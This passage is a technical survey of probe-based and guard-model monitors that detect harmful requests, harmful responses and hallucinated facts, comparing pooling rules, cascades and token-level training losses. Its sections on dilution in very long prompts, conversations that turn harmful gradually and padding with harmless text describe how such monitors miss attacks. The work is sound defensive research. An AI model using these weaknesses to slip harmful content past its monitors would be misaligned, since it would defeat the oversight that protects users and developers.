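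Attention did worse than the mean only when Bakker and Louizos described each activation by its angles to the activations of 600 reference prompts, which they did so that a probe could work on several models. With ordinary activations, the two methods were about equal. Their result is therefore more a reason for caution about learned pooling on small datasets than evidence against attention. McKenzie and colleagues likewise found that the mean did best when training data was scarce and that attention needed more data to catch up.

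EleutherAI compared the rules on two collections of datasets. The mean did better than the last token on one and worse on the other. On the first collection, an attention probe with eight heads mostly beat the mean, while a probe with one head gave mixed results. On the second, the eight-head probe wasn't clearly better than the last token. A last-token reading is a special case of that probe, but training didn't reliably find it.

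The training method can matter more than the pooling rule. EleutherAI's mean probes improved when the researchers switched to a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a probe's weights. On a set of short classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.814 for their linear probe and 0.944 for a logistic regression from earlier work on the same model. They attribute their probe's lower score to training settings tuned for larger probes. Their ten-head attention, rolling-window and MultiMax probes had median AUROCs between 0.978 and 0.984 on the same tasks. For short texts like these, a developer can reasonably start with a well-trained mean probe and switch only if another rule does better on data from the intended use.

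### From short prompts to 900,000 tokens

This advice changes for long texts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested whether the probes could still detect requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts. Nearly all of the roughly 3,200 training examples were single short prompts, and 41 were longer conversations.

For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also used that data, which was all short, to choose the threshold. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because harmful requests are rare in practice.

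The harmless long prompts were ordinary coding requests surrounded by open-source code, and they averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built the harmful ones similarly, placing a short harmful request before, after or within the code. This table gives the results, with the miss rate on short attacks for comparison.

| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long prompts |
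| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long contexts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |

On short attacks, the best and worst probes are only seven points apart. On long ones, the mean-pooled linear probe misses nearly all of them, as expected when a few sentences are averaged in with 900,000 tokens. The ordinary attention probe isn't much better.

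In Kramár and colleagues' results table, attention probes raise no false alarms on long contexts but miss nearly nine in ten attacks. The paper's text instead says that the probes overtrigger on long contexts, which would mean too many false alarms. The table is the better guide here because it records the measurement and fits the effect of dilution on a softmax trained on short texts.

The rolling-window probe avoids most of this by keeping distant text out of each window's average. The percentages fit a test with 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts. If those were the counts, the rolling-window probe missed seven attacks and raised ten false alarms, while MultiMax missed one attack and raised 63 false alarms. The rolling window is the better choice for a service with mostly harmless traffic.

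MultiMax with 20 heads caught every attack, but it also flagged four in five harmless prompts. Each head's maximum tends to rise as the text grows, and adding up 20 maxima adds up 20 such increases, which can push harmless long prompts over a threshold chosen on short ones. (Some MultiMax designs also varied a great deal between random starting points, so 82.14% may not be typical.)

Adjusting the threshold for length might recover some of the performance that attention and MultiMax lose on long prompts, but it's impossible to tell how much without an AUROC for those prompts. The gap between attention and the rolling window doesn't depend on one particular threshold. When the researchers gave missed attacks less weight, which favored higher thresholds, attention missed 92.21% of the long attacks and the rolling-window probe missed 9.96%.

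The effect of changing a probe's pooling rule after training also depends on how the probe was trained. Kramár and colleagues replaced an attention probe's softmax with a hard maximum at test time. The probe then missed no long attacks but flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts. With the same replacement, a probe trained with rolling windows missed 1.73% of the attacks and flagged 1.85% of the harmless prompts. This is probably because ordinary attention can give a token almost no weight, so training does little to correct a wrong value there. A hard maximum can then select that value. Fewer tokens can go uncorrected this way inside a ten-token window.

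Training on long contexts also worked. It cut the attention probe's rate of missed attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, with a false alarm rate of 1.17%, so the attention formula itself can handle a million tokens. But the activations for such long texts didn't fit in the training hardware's memory, and moving them in and out made training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search independently arrived at rules built on maxima. Its final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and falsely flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. The researchers didn't train this probe on long contexts, but the search used some long examples to compare designs, so the result doesn't purely reflect generalization from short texts.

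The attention probe trained on long contexts had a weighted error of 2.38% across all the tests, compared with 2.53% for AlphaEvolve's final design, 2.64% for the rolling-window probe and 6.18% for the linear mean. The difference between AlphaEvolve's design and the rolling-window probe was not statistically significant. These results support choosing a rule that resists dilution, but they don't show which design is best.

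All of these tests used prompts, so none measured how well a probe monitors the model's responses or whether it could stop a response partway through. Unlike the test prompts, a response is written by the model, is usually far shorter than 900,000 tokens, and may contain harmful material through much of its length. The dilution arithmetic still applies, but the percentages measured on prompts don't transfer to responses.

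### Harm that builds up over a conversation

A short window suits a harmful request that fits in a few sentences, but some conversations become harmful only gradually, and each message may look like an ordinary question about computer security. Kramár and colleagues tested such cases with synthetic conversations that began as harmless or ambiguous and became explicitly malicious. They compared these with security conversations that developed similarly but stayed harmless.

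| Detector | Missed harmful conversations | False alarms on harmless conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention, also trained on long contexts | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| MultiMax | 30.50% | 3.28% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 20.85% | 9.84% |
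| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 19.67% |

No probe does well at both catching malicious conversations and leaving harmless ones unflagged. The mean again misses the most malicious conversations, presumably because their harmless openings lower the score. The moving average catches almost all of them, but it also flags three-quarters of the harmless conversations. A probe that reacts to any suspicious passage can't easily distinguish a conversation that turns malicious from a legitimate one on the same subject.

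Training on long contexts nearly solved the previous problem for attention but helps only modestly here, so length is not the main difficulty. MultiMax with 20 heads, which was unusable on long prompts, beats the rolling-window probe on both measures. This is consistent with the idea that separate maxima can combine evidence from several messages. However, the false-alarm rates are consistent with a test set of only 61 harmless conversations, in which case the two probes differ by a single false alarm.

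It's also unclear how much of the error comes from pooling. The training data had only 41 malicious conversations, so the probes had few examples of gradual change to learn from. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the conversation without using any of these pooling rules, missed 13.51% and raised false alarms on 19.67%.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A probe that makes too many mistakes to be used alone can still help select which texts need a closer check. In a *cascade*, the monitor accepts texts that score below a lower threshold, flags texts that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a larger, more expensive model.

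The best probe from McKenzie and colleagues catches 43% of high-stakes conversations with a 1% false-alarm rate. If one in a thousand conversations is high-stakes, then in a million conversations the probe would catch 430 and raise 9,990 false alarms. Users would not tolerate a system that acted on every flag, but having a language model check the roughly 10,400 flagged conversations takes far less compute than having it check all million. The probe could also be set to allow more false alarms so that it misses fewer real cases.

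Kramár and colleagues combined their rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade, which sent about 8% of cases to Flash at its best setting. At that setting, its weighted error was lower than that of the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%), and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every case. Sending more cases to Flash made the result worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong.

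The uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap, so the improvement over Flash alone may be partly luck. An appendix puts the share of cases sent to Flash at about 3%, not 8%. If every case cost the same, those shares would mean a thirty-third or a twelfth of Flash's cost. Either would be a large saving, but a fiftieth is possible only if the deferred cases cost less than average or the cost calculation weighted them differently.

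McKenzie and colleagues' cascade instead ranked all conversations by probe score, sent a chosen percentage closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those conversations. This beat the probe or the language model alone across a range of budgets. Even adding a small language model that did worse than the probe helped, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

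Choosing cases near the median works in this experiment because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median falls where the two classes meet. In ordinary traffic, perhaps one conversation in a thousand is dangerous, and the median conversation is clearly harmless. The same rule would use the budget on harmless cases and leave the doubtful ones, somewhere in the top few percent, to the probe, so a deployed version would have to choose its range differently.

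A cascade also can't recover an attack that the probe confidently accepts. The chance of missing an attack is

P(miss) = P(s ≤ a) + P(a < s < b) × m,

where s is the probe's score, a and b are the lower and upper thresholds, and m is the chance that the larger model misses an attack sent to it. If dilution puts 90% of long attacks below a, the cascade misses at least 90% of them, however good the larger model is. The pooling rule in the first stage therefore still matters.

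The choice of the second model also matters. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41% of the long attacks but only 11.37% of the short ones.

### Dilution at the last token

A language model that classifies a text usually produces its judgment at the last token. Attention has to carry the relevant evidence to that token, and it may carry less of it when the text is longer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested this with 15 guard models, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. The researchers placed passages labeled safe or unsafe in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words.

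The share of unsafe passages that the guards caught fell by an average of 50 points from the shortest texts to the longest, while their accuracy on safe passages fell by only 1.3 points. The models differed widely, with one dropping from 84% to 69% and another from 66% to 15%. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, which four guards often produced at the longest length and the experimenters counted as errors.

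Chen and colleagues also filled long texts with repeated copies of the unsafe passage, to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection fell by 18 points, from 85% to 68%, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless text. Length alone may therefore explain about a third of the 51-point decline, and dilution most of the rest.

In six of the guards, the share of attention that the final input token gave to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest texts. The longest texts were 128 times longer, so weighting all tokens equally would have reduced the passage's share much more. The decline was still enough to weaken the guards' preference for "unsafe" over "safe", and many verdicts changed. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the text, attention to unsafe content didn't decline.

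Two interventions support the view that the surrounding text helps cause the guards to miss unsafe passages. Showing the guards only the unsafe passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, whereas showing them an equal amount of random filler lowered it to 24.0%. In the 5% of attention heads that most consistently picked out the passage, multiplying attention to it by eight raised detection by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The modest gain suggests that weaker attention in the selected heads explains only part of the failure.

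A last-token probe relies on the same kind of position, so dilution can weaken it too, even though the probe doesn't average across tokens. Chen and colleagues tested the guards' verdicts and didn't train probes, so the size of the effect on a probe is unknown. The final activation might retain evidence that the model doesn't use in its verdict.

Their tests covered responses as well as prompts. The guards caught 83.5% of unsafe responses when the unsafe passage made up at least half of the text, and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. These were short responses padded with Wikipedia text, so the guards may perform differently on a long answer that a model writes on one subject.

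The simplest remedy was to split the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, check each separately, and flag the whole text if any chunk looked unsafe. This amounts to taking a maximum over windows, with a language model as the scorer. Chen and colleagues chose the chunk size based on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or a response. They measured the result with F1, a score out of 100 that falls with missed cases and false alarms. At 32,768 words, chunking raised the average F1 of six guards from 40.2 to 79.4. Sharpening the softmax in the selected attention heads took less computation but restored less of the lost F1.

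Chunking produces more verdicts, and each one could be a false alarm. It also removes context. The unsafe passages in these tests made sense by themselves, so a single chunk could contain all the evidence, but in a conversation that turns harmful over many messages, every chunk might look harmless.

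## Training token detectors from labels on whole responses

A monitor that can stop a response midway needs a good score at every token, but most safety datasets label only whole responses. Labeling tokens by hand is slow, and annotators may disagree about which words in a dangerous paragraph are dangerous. Copying the response's label onto every token avoids this work, but it trains the probe to treat an opening like "Here is some background" as harmful whenever something harmful follows it.

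Researchers call this kind of problem *multiple-instance learning*. Somebody labels a bag of items, and the training procedure has to work out which items earned the label. Here the bag is a response and the items are its tokens. In the usual version, a bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive:

y = max_t y_t,

where y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and y_t is the unknown label of token t. A harmless response of 500 tokens supplies 500 token labels, all of them 0. A harmful one only establishes that the 500 labels aren't all 0. Nearly all the firm evidence about single tokens therefore comes from harmless responses.

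The assumption makes more sense if y_t means that the text up to and including token t is harmful, rather than token t alone. Instructions for making a poison, for example, can consist entirely of ordinary words. Causal attention lets h_t carry information about the earlier tokens as well as token t.

### Two exchanges that begin the same way

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the moving-average monitor for bioweapons requests. The successor comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper explains the problem with copied labels using two imagined exchanges that begin with the same harmless text. The exchange that turns harmful is labeled 1, and the one that stays harmless is labeled 0.

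The probe must give the shared prefix the same scores in both exchanges, because activations depend only on the text so far. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when the label is 0, where p is the predicted probability of harm. Across the pair, each prefix token adds

−ln p − ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes a harmless prefix toward 0.5. If nine in ten of the training exchanges that begin this way turn harmful, it pushes the prefix toward 0.9.

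The value 0.5 is a correct forecast of how the exchange will end, but a monitor that can cut off responses has to detect whether anything harmful has appeared yet. The forecast also depends on how common harmful exchanges are in the training data, and they are usually much rarer in real traffic.

The remedy starts by averaging the token scores over the last 16 tokens:

z_t = (s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−15}) / 16.

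It then computes the cross-entropy at every position and gives more weight to positions with higher averages:

L = Σ w_t · CE(y, σ(z_t)), w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u/τ), τ = 1.

CE is the cross-entropy, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a probability. The weights are the same as in softmax pooling, but they apply to the loss at each position, so the probe doesn't need to combine its scores into one.

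The table works this out for three exchanges with 100 scored positions each.

| Exchange | Averaged scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, detected | 80 at −4, then 20 at +3 | 3.22 | 0.06 |
| Harmful, missed | 100 at −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Harmless, with a false alarm | 95 at −4, 5 at +3 | 0.17 | 3.00 |

In the detected exchange, the probe's scores stay low through the harmless prefix and rise when the harm begins, as a monitor's should. With equal weights, the probe still has a large loss because 80 harmless positions carry the label 1. Softmax weighting gives those 80 positions only 0.4% of the total weight. In the missed exchange, all positions score alike, so the softmax weights are equal and the loss stays high until some part of the response scores higher.

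The five false-alarm positions get 98% of the weight, which makes the loss about 18 times as large as with equal weights. That suits a monitor that blocks everything after a single flag. Weighting by the absolute value of the score would not work, because the harmless prefix of the detected exchange would get 92% of the weight and the loss would penalize the probe's confident, correct scores there.

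The 16-token average keeps one stray token from dominating the weights. At run time, Cunningham and colleagues replace it with an exponential moving average, which takes less storage. The replacement should work if both averages cover tokens of about the same age. Tokens in a 16-token mean are 7.5 positions old on average. In an exponential moving average, the weighted average age is (1 − α)/α positions, which is 9 for α = 0.1 and only 1 for α = 0.5. In experiments by He and colleagues, who use the same combination of averages, detection got steadily worse as α rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

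### Ablations and deployment

To see which parts of the method mattered, Cunningham and colleagues trained variants of the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the variants on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. They set each variant's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

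The probe with neither softmax weighting nor smoothing let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. The combination also beat a loss based on the highest probability so far, which imitates a monitor that can't take back a flag. With that loss, only the highest-scoring position affects the training update, which can make training difficult. Even when phased in gradually, that loss did worse than the combination. Smoothing windows of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

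Reading every layer of the model reduced the share of successful attacks to about 1.4%, and using fewer layers was consistently worse. The benefit of using every layer may be specific to linear probes. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security lab at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a probe that contains a small attention network. Its AUROC for streaming detection rose from 0.977 with one layer to 0.982 with three, and further layers added little.

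The final system is a cascade in which the probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An escalated exchange's final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system for a month from December 1, 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal.

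For every million queries, the probe escalated 55,000 and the system refused 500, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges went through. The 0.05% refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how a probe would perform alone. It also isn't a false-alarm rate, since some of the 500 may have been real attempts to get weapons information.

The paper compares this refusal rate with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but two of Anthropic's intermediate systems without probes had even lower rates, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe's clearer benefit is that the final system needs about an eighth of the computation used by the less demanding intermediate system. However, the probe raised more flags on harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

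### Other ways to get token labels

Some developers create token labels before training. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge every sentence in a collection of responses, and kept the 29,000 responses whose sentence labels agreed with the label on the whole response. In harmful sentences, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left function words unmarked. They had first tried asking a strong model to pick out harmful words, and comparing the word probabilities of an uncensored model with those of a safety-trained one, but neither method gave sensible labels. Their final rule is also crude, since it would mark "water" in "add water" as harmful.

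They then fine-tuned separate monitors of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these labels. One term in the training loss expresses the multiple-instance assumption:

−ln(1 − c + c·m),

where c is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful and m is the highest probability at any token. If c is 0.9 and m is 0.1, the loss is 1.66, and raising m to 0.9 cuts it to 0.09. When c is 0, the loss is 0 whatever the tokens score, so this term can't suppress false alarms in harmless responses. The token labels have to do that.

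The largest monitor had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) of 97.5. On average, the method needed only the first 18% of a response's tokens. This is less impressive than it sounds, because harmful words are spread evenly through these responses and the monitor stops after at most ten tokens that it classifies as harmful. The monitor is a second language model running alongside the first, so it takes far more computation than a probe.

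*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a procedure for finding the point where a response becomes unsafe. For every prefix of the response, a model writes several continuations, and the procedure checks how many are unsafe. This check alone would wrongly flag some harmless prefixes, since models can produce harmful text after almost any prefix, so a language model also judges the prefix by itself. The boundary is the first token whose prefix fails both checks, and every later token takes the response's label.

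This approach assumes that an unsafe response never becomes safe again. A closing safety warning gets the same label as the unsafe instructions before it, which is reasonable for a monitor that would already have stopped the response. The larger drawback is the amount of computation. With eight continuations per prefix, a 500-token response would need 4,000 continuations.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, avoid this expense by having the detector revise its own targets. In the first pass through the training data, every token of a harmful response has a target of 1. In later passes, the target for token t is

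q_t = β + (1 − β) c_t,

where c_t measures how much of the rise in predicted risk had happened by token t in the previous pass, and β falls from 1 to 0 over the passes. Suppose the predicted risk at four successive tokens was 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Counting the rise from zero, c_t is 0.11, 0.11, 0.56 and 1. With β = 0.5, the new targets are 0.56, 0.56, 0.78 and 1.

On a test with 467 safe and 533 unsafe responses, the revised targets cut false alarms from 137 to 38 but raised the number of missed unsafe responses from 10 to 31. The exact schedule hardly mattered, since dropping β to 0 after a single pass gave nearly the same result. The detector added about 12% to the time per request.

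It also had a higher F1 than the streaming version of Qwen3Guard on four of five datasets after Wei and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same data. Deciding whether to flag a response may therefore not require expensive boundary labels. But self-revision works only if the detector's early guesses are roughly right. If the score jumps at a topic word in the first pass, the revised targets reinforce the jump.

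SingProbe stays closer to the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss but changes how training starts. A new probe's scores are nearly random, so a token that scores high by chance can get much of the softmax weight. SingProbe therefore weights all tokens equally until the predicted probabilities spread out, then gradually introduces the softmax weights. Like the original loss, it assumes that the highest-scoring tokens are the ones responsible for the response's label. It adds less than 0.5% to the time per token. *NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming guard that needs neither token labels nor training.

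### Testing scores against annotated text

A detector can classify a response correctly even if its high scores don't fall on the harmful part. The F1 score that Wei and colleagues report for streaming counts an alarm anywhere in a harmful response as a success, and they acknowledge that it ignores timing. In one of their examples, a user asks for euphemistic ways to mock someone's weight. The alarm comes at token 105, a formatting token, after the model has written four taunts.

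The SingProbe team built a test with annotations inside each response. A language model labeled the text up to the end of each sentence as safe or unsafe, and people checked the labels on 210 responses. The set includes refusals of harmful requests and harmful answers that follow a disclaimer or answers to harmless questions. A larger version has 2,428 responses.

The team trained four probes with the same data, base model and architecture, and varied only the training method. One method came from Kelp, an earlier streaming guard that makes its risk estimate rise in a similar way over every response. The table gives the AUROC for classifying whole responses and for classifying tokens, with one version of Qwen3Guard for comparison.

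| Method | Whole responses (210) | Tokens (210 responses) | Tokens (2,428 responses) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy with equal weights | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ loss | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.934 |
| Kelp | 0.994 | 0.909 | 0.898 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (4B, strict) | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.853 |

The softmax-weighted loss beats equal weights on tokens by about three points in both sets, which is good evidence for the shared-prefix argument. SingProbe's change to early training has no clear benefit, because it leads on the small set but trails on the large one. Kelp is the best of the four probes at classifying whole responses and the worst at classifying tokens, so developers can't assume that a guard with good response-level results also finds the right passage.

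The token figures overstate how well the detectors locate harm. A detector that gave every token in a harmful response a score of 1 and every token in a harmless response a score of 0 could not locate harm within a response. But if a fifth of all harmless tokens came from the openings of harmful responses, its token AUROC, calculated over all responses together, would still be 0.90. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than how close any of them gets to 1.

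The annotations also label nothing smaller than a sentence. The Constitutional Classifiers++ entry reproduces only the loss, on SingProbe's architecture, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's linear probe. The team also tested all four probes against the word labels from Li and colleagues. Each scored about 0.95, but a manual check found a lot of noise in those labels.

### Topics, correlates and forecasts

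A multiple-instance loss can be low for any token score that separates harmful responses from harmless ones. If every harmful exchange in the training data contains a pathogen's name and no harmless exchange does, a probe that detects only those names will have almost no loss. Response labels can't correct this unless some harmless exchanges contain the same names.

A detector could classify most of the responses in Li and colleagues' data correctly from the topic alone. Harmful prompts produced 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful responses and 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless ones, so a detector that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would catch 98.8% of the harmful responses and pass 62.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete responses and ran it on unfinished ones. It performed about the same, catching 98.4% of the harmful responses and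 passing 63.2% of the harmless ones.

The match could be a coincidence, but we'd expect it from a model that flags a response when the first few words reveal a dangerous subject. The monitor of the same size trained with token labels passed 97.7% of the harmless responses, so it must have learned more than the topic.

He and colleagues tested for this problem with 448 harmless prompts that contained terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens. The prompts were crossword clues, typo corrections, translations and similar requests. Every probe did worse on them than on the ordinary biology tests, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. That classifier doesn't pool token scores, so the pooling rule can't be the whole explanation.

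Their own method, which averages the eight highest-scoring windows and penalizes uneven scores in harmless exchanges, improves scores considerably on ordinary tests. They measured this with AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. On the biology tests with a Llama model, training with the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss gave a score of 65.4%. Averaging eight windows raised this to 78.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 82.2%.

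On the keyword prompts, though, the full method improved ordinary AUROC by only 1.5 points with the same model. It handled a novelist's question about naming a fictional disease "Neo-Ebola" but failed on requests for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. Requiring several windows to agree can't help much when the whole conversation is about spreading a disease.

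Better harmless examples address the cause more directly. SingProbe uses generated pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. In multiple-instance terms, the harmless prompt in each pair labels the shared words as harmless.

Even a probe that detects more than the topic may respond to signs that harm is coming, rather than to harm already in the text. SingProbe took 500 response openings that its annotations marked as safe, recorded the probe's score at the last token, and had the model continue each opening eight times. Another guard model judged the continuations. About 2% were unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest.

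The loss should have kept scores low on these harmless openings, yet the scores still help predict whether the continuation will be harmful. Some of this may come from the prompt, since a harmful request can raise both the score and the chance of a harmful continuation. Similarly, in a response that begins by explaining that poaching is illegal, the monitor from Li and colleagues reacts to the word "However", just before the response offers a guide for people who want to poach anyway.

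An early warning like this is useful for stopping a response, but it marks the wrong word when the goal is to highlight the harmful passage or penalize particular tokens in training.

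## Finding short factual errors inside long answers

Highlighting the right words matters most for factual errors, which can be as short as one digit. An answer can be polite, fluent and right in nearly every detail but still give the wrong dose of a drug. Researchers call false or unsupported content in a model's output a *hallucination*.

Such errors are usually short in the RAGTruth dataset, which contains 17,790 answers that six language models wrote from source documents. Annotators marked every passage that contradicts the documents or has no support in them. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, counted 13,277 marked spans in 2.3 million tokens (here, whole words). About 5% of the text is hallucinated. The median span is 5 tokens long and the mean is 9.4. Only one span in ten is a single token, and about one in eleven is longer than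 20.

The average answer has about 130 words, and the median error takes up 4% of it. Errors come in runs. After a hallucinated word, the next word is hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a supported word.

### Probes for made-up names and dates

RAGTruth tests whether an answer is supported by its source documents. Obeso and colleagues wanted to detect statements that are false in the real world, so they needed long answers with many checkable facts. They wrote about ten times as many prompts as an existing set of 2,280, covering medicine, law, science, biographies and requests for citations. They told the models to include as many specific details as possible, which probably produced more errors than ordinary use would.

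Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, numbers and citations in each answer, searched the web for each one, and judged it supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted both unsupported and unverifiable items as hallucinated. They discarded any span that didn't match the answer word for word, because Claude occasionally "corrected" a claim that the answer never made. The median span was again 5 tokens.

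A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, and the annotator caught 729 (81%). It correctly labeled every planted error it checked, so the ones it missed were all errors it never checked. But it also rejected 15.8% of the unchanged facts.

That false-alarm rate limits what the results can show. If 30% of the entities in real answers are wrong, more than a quarter of the "hallucinated" labels would be mistakes, and even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.87 when measured against the annotator's labels. The best probes score about 0.90. Either the labels on real answers are more accurate than this calculation assumes, or the probes repeat some of the annotator's mistakes, perhaps by flagging facts that are true but obscure.

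The next problem was how to train on spans that are longer than the errors in them. Copying the label onto every token in "born in 2002" would penalize the probe for giving "born" a low score. The training loss therefore has two parts:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i · CE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s CE(y_s, max_{i in s} p_i).

Here p_i is the hallucination probability the probe assigns to token i, y_i and y_s are the labels of the token and the span, and CE is the cross-entropy. The first sum covers every token, with a weight w_i of 10 inside annotated spans and 1 elsewhere. The second sum covers only the annotated spans and uses the highest p_i in each. ω rises from 0 to 1 during training.

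Suppose a probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" error probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9. If the date is wrong, the token-wise loss before weighting is 8.4, nearly all of it from the three tokens that the probe correctly scored low, while the span-maximum loss is 0.1. If the date is right, the span-maximum loss is 2.3, all from "02".

The span-maximum loss is multiple-instance learning with a bag of about five tokens instead of several hundred, so far fewer tokens could contain the error. The token-wise part of the loss helps early in training, as SingProbe's initial equal weights do.

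Once ω reaches 1, the words between annotated spans no longer affect training. They don't affect the main results either, because Obeso and colleagues score each entity by its highest token score and compare false entities with true ones. A false alarm on an ordinary word would annoy a user, but it doesn't lower these results.

The researchers trained two kinds of probe on roughly 25,000 answers from five models. One was a linear probe near the end of the model, and the other, a LoRA probe, also trained small additions to the model's weights. They compared these with three measures of uncertainty. *Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and *perplexity* measures how improbable the chosen token was. *Semantic entropy* measures how much the meanings differ among ten continuations that the model writes from just before the entity. The table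 gives the AUROC for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Math solutions | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes' advantage is clearest on long answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, plain entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.938 to 0.918), and semantic entropy narrowly beat the probe on math. Entropy is probably less useful in a long answer because a model can be uncertain about wording as well as facts.

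Probes trained on long answers also transferred better than probes trained on trivia. Those trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 below trivia-trained probes on trivia, but those trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below long-answer probes on long answers. Probes that read another model's answers usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04.

The highest token score in a math solution predicted whether its final answer was wrong. This result is more surprising, because nobody trained the probes on math or labeled any entities in the solutions. The probes must therefore detect something broader than invented names, although this test doesn't show whether the high score falls on the mistaken step.

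These probes still make too many mistakes for most uses. With a threshold that flags 10% of true entities, the LoRA probe catches 72% of the false ones in long factual answers. In an answer with 50 checkable facts, five of them wrong, it would highlight three or four errors and four or five true statements. Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token scored too high. On a set of hard factual questions, reducing false answers by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

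### The first token of an error

If a model hasn't learned who wrote a paper, many names are plausible. Once it has generated "Chris", "topher" may be nearly certain, even if nobody named Christopher wrote the paper. So we expect uncertainty to be highest at the start of a hallucination.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, confirmed this on RAGTruth. They recovered the next-token probabilities of four of the models that wrote the dataset's answers and tested how well entropy separates hallucinated tokens from the rest. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated span and barely above 0.5 for later ones. It varied widely between responses, so a jump in entropy isn't a reliable sign of hallucination by itself.

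In "born in 2002", the informative token comes last, but only because the annotated span starts before the error does.

Averaging over a span loses much of this signal. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.8 means that the first hallucinated token scores 1.19 standard deviations above ordinary ones on average. If a span has seven tokens, the other six carry no signal, and the noise is independent, averaging shrinks the gap to 1.19/√7, or 0.45 standard deviations, and the AUROC for telling false spans from true ones falls to 0.62. Using the maximum instead gives only 0.65, because any of the six uninformative tokens can produce the highest score.

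The maximum is much more useful if the probe consistently gives uninformative tokens low scores. The span-maximum loss allows this, but copying the label onto every token discourages it.

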